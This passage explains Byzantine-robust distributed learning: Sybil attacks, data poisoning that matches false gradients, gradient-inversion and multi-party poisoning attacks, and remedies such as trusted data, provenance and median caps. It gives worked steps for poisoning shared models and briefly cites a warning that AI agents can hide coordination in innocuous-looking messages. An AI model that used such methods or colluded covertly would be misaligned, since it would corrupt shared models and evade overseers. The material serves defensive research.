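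If $f$ of $n$ sources may be Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a limited error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that the guaranteed error is then at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the honest average loss. With three Byzantine sources out of ten, the middle fraction is 0.75 if $B = 0$ and 3 if $B = 1$. If $B^2 = 2$, the limit falls to a quarter of the sources, and three in ten are too many for any guarantee.

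The proof again compares two cases that look identical to the server. Suppose three sources have data that fit best at a distant model $z$, four have data that slightly favor a model at 0, and three have data that strongly favor 0. If the last three are false, the honest optimum is close to $z$, because the middle four have little influence on it. With losses a hundredth as curved as the others', they move it only about 1% of the way from $z$ to 0. If the first three are false, the honest optimum is 0. A majority with weak evidence therefore cannot protect the group from a minority with apparently strong evidence.

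Older work assumed a fixed limit on disagreement, which corresponds to $B = 0$. Allouah and colleagues show that even simple regression can violate this assumption. Suppose two honest sources fit the line $y = \theta x$. One has the single point $x=1, y=0$ and the other has $x=0, y=1$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so the gap between them has no upper limit, although the sources satisfy the broader condition with $B = 1$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) similarly argues that the fixed limit is too restrictive for some harmless cases in which sources have different losses but the same best model. Researchers still need some assumption of this kind because, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains, a Byzantine source looks the same as an honest one with unusual losses.

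These are worst-case results, and real attacks may do less harm. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest sources, each holding one data point, and three Byzantine ones. Their robust method still learned the task under four well-known attacks.

Some differences between honest reports are only differences of scale, which sources can remove before reporting. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 5 for two honest sources, and the server's current estimate is 6. The loss has a curvature of 1 at one source and 3 at the other, so they send gradients of 1 and 3. If a third source sends a false gradient of 1.1, trimming the highest and lowest reports removes both honest gradients and keeps the false one. In Wu and Shi's method, each source divides its gradient by its own curvature and subtracts the result from the current estimate. Both honest sources then report 5,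 so the trimmed result is 5 whatever the third source sends. In practice, sources have to estimate their curvature, so some error remains. The method also requires the sources to share the same best value, which the server cannot confirm from their reports alone.

### Ten names, fewer sources

All these limits depend on the share of sources that are false, so the server has to know how many separate sources it has. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is when no trusted authority confirms identities. Even in a network where every message arrives and participants can encrypt what they send, a participant can tell that two strangers are different only by giving them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

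A test of each participant's computing power limits the number of false identities but does not eliminate them. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as 100 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and create as many identities as it likes.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers gives attackers more openings. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, ten dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even a single weak attacker can succeed if members run their tests at different times. Among 1,000 honest members, the attacker can approach 100 separate groups of ten and obtain a different identity from each. If every dishonest participant did this, a system designed to withstand false reports from a third of its identities would withstand dishonesty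 in only one participant out of 300. The problem is large in practice. Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, according to Farhadkhani and colleagues.

Real, honest participants can also count as fewer sources than they seem. Suppose five robots score the bridge at 8, but four of them copied the figure from the fifth. The depot has five valid signatures and one observation. More generally, if $n$ reports each have a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, their average has a variance of

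$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)c\big).$$

With ten reports and $c = 0.5$, the variance of the average is $0.55\sigma^2$, slightly higher than the $0.5\sigma^2$ from averaging two independent reports. A hundred reports would lower it only to $0.505\sigma^2$.

Sources may not be independent even when there is no visible copying between them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that AI agents can hide coordination in messages that look like ordinary conversation, even to an observer who sees all of them.

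Other robots can cross the bridge and dispute a claim about its travel time, but they can't check a report of a private reward, such as how much a trip was worth to the reporting robot's own customer, because nobody else has seen it. The depot can't check it either, even if it knows exactly who sent the report and that the robot didn't copy it from anyone. Discarding unusual reports is also hard to justify when sources have different interests. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider it unethical in areas such as content moderation, because it can mean ignoring minority views.

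### False data can replace false messages

Researchers have often treated false gradients as a less realistic threat than false data, especially when trusted machines do the calculations. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that for some systems the two are equally powerful. In the systems they study, each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$, and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

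$$\sum_{n}\mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,\mathcal{D}_n)+\sum_{n}\mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the model's error on the user's data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between the personal and global models.

Suppose an attacker can lead the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that settle at a fixed value. The theorem shows that the attacker can also get as close as it likes to that target by calculating gradients correctly on a false dataset. The converse also holds. To build the dataset, the attacker finds a personal model that would produce the final false gradient, then creates enough data with that model's answers for the system to learn it.

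For example, if the penalty is the squared distance, the global model is the plain average of the personal models. Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 5, and one attacker wants a global model of 8. The attacker needs a personal model of 35, since $(9\times5+35)/10=8$, so it submits data in which the right answer is always 35. The server can audit every calculation without finding an error.

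The theorem requires the losses to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the learning rate to be constant. It also requires that a user who supplies enough honest data always obtains the personal model that fits it. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions, but deep neural networks generally do not. In a test on handwritten digits, one attacker tried to make the model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. An effective attack needed 2,000 invented images against 60,000 honest ones.

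*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested how far the result extends to neural networks. The attack searched for images whose gradients imitated a harmful gradient, and added them while the network learned to classify photographs into ten categories. With a basic training method and plain averaging, 1% of poisoned images made training break down in three of four runs. With Adam, a common method that rescales each step, the attack slowed training but did not make it break down. With 20% of the data poisoned, the network took at least four times as long to reach its best accuracy, which fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, depending on the attack. False gradients reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing under either method, even at a share of 1%. Poisoned data was therefore weaker than false gradients but could still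 ruin training. However, the attacker had the advantage of knowing the network's parameters and being able to design new images at every step.

A further difference concerns how well the model performs on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measure how much the learned model can change when one honest training example changes. A model that is too sensitive to single examples may do well in training and badly afterwards. For convex losses, data poisoning by $f$ of $n$ participants adds sensitivity in proportion to

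$$\frac{f}{n-f}.$$

With Byzantine participants, when they make up at least a third of the group, the addition can be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}.$$

With 49 bad participants out of 100, these expressions equal 0.96 and 4.95. Byzantine participants can watch the training and change their messages when an honest example changes, whereas a data poisoner must choose a dataset in advance. Boudou and colleagues give no comparable lower bound for smaller groups of Byzantine participants.

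### Raising the odds with genuine examples

An attacker may not need false data at all if it can choose which true examples to send. In Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, $m$ parties supply training examples in turn and the attacker controls $k$ of them. It may change the probabilities with which these parties send each example, by at most $p$ in total. If $p = 1$, it controls their messages completely. The attacker wants the trained model to have some bad property, such as failing on one particular case. If this would happen with probability $\mu$ without an attack, some choice of $k$ parties allows the attacker to raise the probability to about

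$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}.$$

Suppose the risk is 1%. With $p = 1$, an attacker who controls half the parties raises it to 10%, and one who controls three in ten raises it to 4%. If the attacker controls three in ten but has only half as much freedom with them ($p = 0.5$), the risk rises to 2%.

Whenever a party controlled by the attacker has to send an example, the attacker draws a genuine one and simulates the rest of the training. It sends the example if the simulation ends with the bad property, and otherwise draws again. Every example could have come from an honest party, and its label is correct if honest labels are, so checking examples one at a time does not reveal the attack. Blagoev and colleagues' attacker used a similar method when it submitted the longest correct answer out of 80.

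The theorem applies to any learning method, including one with built-in defences, but its conditions are demanding. The attacker must be able to draw realistic examples from every party's data, including the honest parties'. The messages alone must determine the final model, with no hidden randomness. The attack also requires an existing risk to amplify. If the risk is one in a million, an attacker who controls three in ten parties raises it to about one in 16,000. A defence can therefore help by making the bad outcome very unlikely before any attack.

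### What the remedies assume and cost

The most direct remedy is for the server to collect some data of its own. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a condition for how accurate this trusted data has to be:

$$\lVert\nabla f_0(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\le\eta_0+\eta_1\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \eta_1<1,$$

where $f_0$ is the loss on the trusted data and $f$ the honest participants' average loss. If $\eta_0$ is small, the trusted data gives roughly the right direction while the model is far from its best. Close to the best model, it can still be wrong by up to $\sqrt{\eta_0}$. In the bridge example, a depot that sent its own robot across at a quiet hour might score the bridge at 7 and take this as support for the liars. To find the honest average of 5, it would need trips with the same mix of loads and hours as the honest robots, and would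 have to repeat them as conditions changed. Bouaziz and colleagues note that many defences against poisoning depend on clean data or other strong assumptions, and that attackers may still find ways around them.

Identity checks are meant to keep out invented participants. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that researchers most often propose certification by a trusted authority, which has to ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity. The authority becomes a central point of failure in a decentralised system, and participants may lose their anonymity. Douceur warns that a system may depend on such an authority without its designers noticing. For instance, one storage network identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Identity checks would not stop the three colluders at the bridge, because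 they are real robots with one identity each.

Provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of data came from, would expose the four copied scores if the record went back to the original observation and every agent that passed the data on preserved it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list provenance among the open research problems for systems of AI agents. Even a complete record would show only that a figure came from a certain sensor, which may be faulty or fed false signals. Strictly requiring provenance would also exclude honest sources that keep no records, and the records might reveal where people have been.

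Overlapping observation comes closer to testing whether a report is true. The depot can send several robots over the same bridge at the same time, so honest reports should match. It has to choose the robots at random, or the colluders may arrange to check one another. If three of the ten robots collude and the depot sends three, the colluders have a majority 18% of the time. If it sends five, they have one 8% of the time, and if it sends seven, they can never have one. Each extra robot makes a trip that it could have used to deliver a parcel. The method cannot check private rewards, which only one robot observes.

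Paying for truthful reports also relies on overlap. In peer prediction schemes, a participant's payment depends on how its report compares with those of others. Suppose the bridge is clear on 80% of days, and two robots each earn 1 point whenever their reports match. Honest robots earn 1 point a day, but so do robots that always report "clear" without looking. A better scheme also deducts a point whenever a robot's report matches its partner's report from another, unrelated day. Honest reports match across days with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, so honest robots earn an average of 0.32 points, while those that always report "clear" earn nothing. However, two colluders who both report the opposite of what they see also average 0.32 points. The scheme also won't deter an attacker who expects to gain more from a false report than the scheme pays for a true one.

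Limiting each source's influence doesn't require knowing the truth. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' system, the server can replace the squared distance in the penalty with the ordinary distance, which caps how hard any one user can pull on the global model. When the model is a single number, the global model becomes the median of the personal models, so the attacker who claimed 35 against nine honest users at 5 would have no effect on it. In the digit experiment, the false-gradient attack that succeeded with the squared distance failed with the ordinary one.

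The cap also restricts honest users with unusual data. With three colluders at the bridge, the median is further from the honest average than the plain average is. A cap also doesn't fully remove the incentive to lie. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a proof that the geometric median, which extends the median to several dimensions, still slightly rewards strategic reports. They say the general problem of designing learning methods that never reward lying is mostly unsolved. A cap per account also depends on a reliable identity check. An attacker with ten accounts that all claim 35 would outnumber the nine honest users and move the median to 35.
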